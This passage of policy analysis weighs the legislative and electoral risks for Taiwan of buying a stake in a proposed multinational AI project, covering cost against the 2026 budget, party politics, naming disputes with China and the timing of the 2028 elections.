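Lawmakers could come to see the project as tribute paid to a protector who promises nothing in return, and the price would encourage that view. The $50 billion estimated earlier for a 5% stake is more than half of Taiwan's 2026 central government budget of $93 billion, which the legislature passed only in August, according to *Legislature Approves US$93 Billion Budget for 2026 After Record Delay* (Chen and Wong, 2026). Spread over ten years, the stake would still take about 5% of the budget each year. If lawmakers cut the funding by 38%, as they did the defence request, Taiwan would have a 3.1% stake, enough for a place on the board under Forethought's plan.

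The easiest protection is to show the opposition the draft before anyone signs it. The KMT's February requests for an impact assessment, hearings and help for affected industries would require nothing from the founders, and the TPP's main complaint was that the cabinet had told lawmakers nothing. Public pressure from American officials would work less well. It did not get the defence budget through in January, and it would strengthen the argument that Taiwan was paying tribute.

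A humiliating name could unite parties that disagree on most other issues. The Taipei Times' *Legislature condemns China's obstruction* (2026) reports that in June the legislature unanimously passed a DPP motion condemning Beijing's obstruction of Lai's trip to Eswatini. If the project's other members renamed Taiwan to accommodate China, the KMT could attack the government for accepting the insult, and the DPP would find it hard to defend staying in the project.

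A change of government is more likely to change how Taiwan acts as a member than to end its membership. A KMT president would probably let Taiwanese firms keep selling chips to American customers, and Beijing might be more tolerant of Taiwan's seat, as it was of Taiwan's place at the World Health Assembly under the last KMT government. But a party that wants to cooperate with the mainland on AI might resist the project's rules on keeping chips and models from China, which may be what the founders value most.

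The election calendar adds to this risk, because a project that opened in the autumn of 2027 would send its charter to Taipei just before the presidential and legislative elections of January 2028. If the founders missed the summer of 2027, they would do better to wait until the new president takes office in May 2028. Otherwise they should seek KMT votes rather than settle for a bare majority of the DPP and TPP, because KMT legislators who had voted for the charter would find it harder to disown later.
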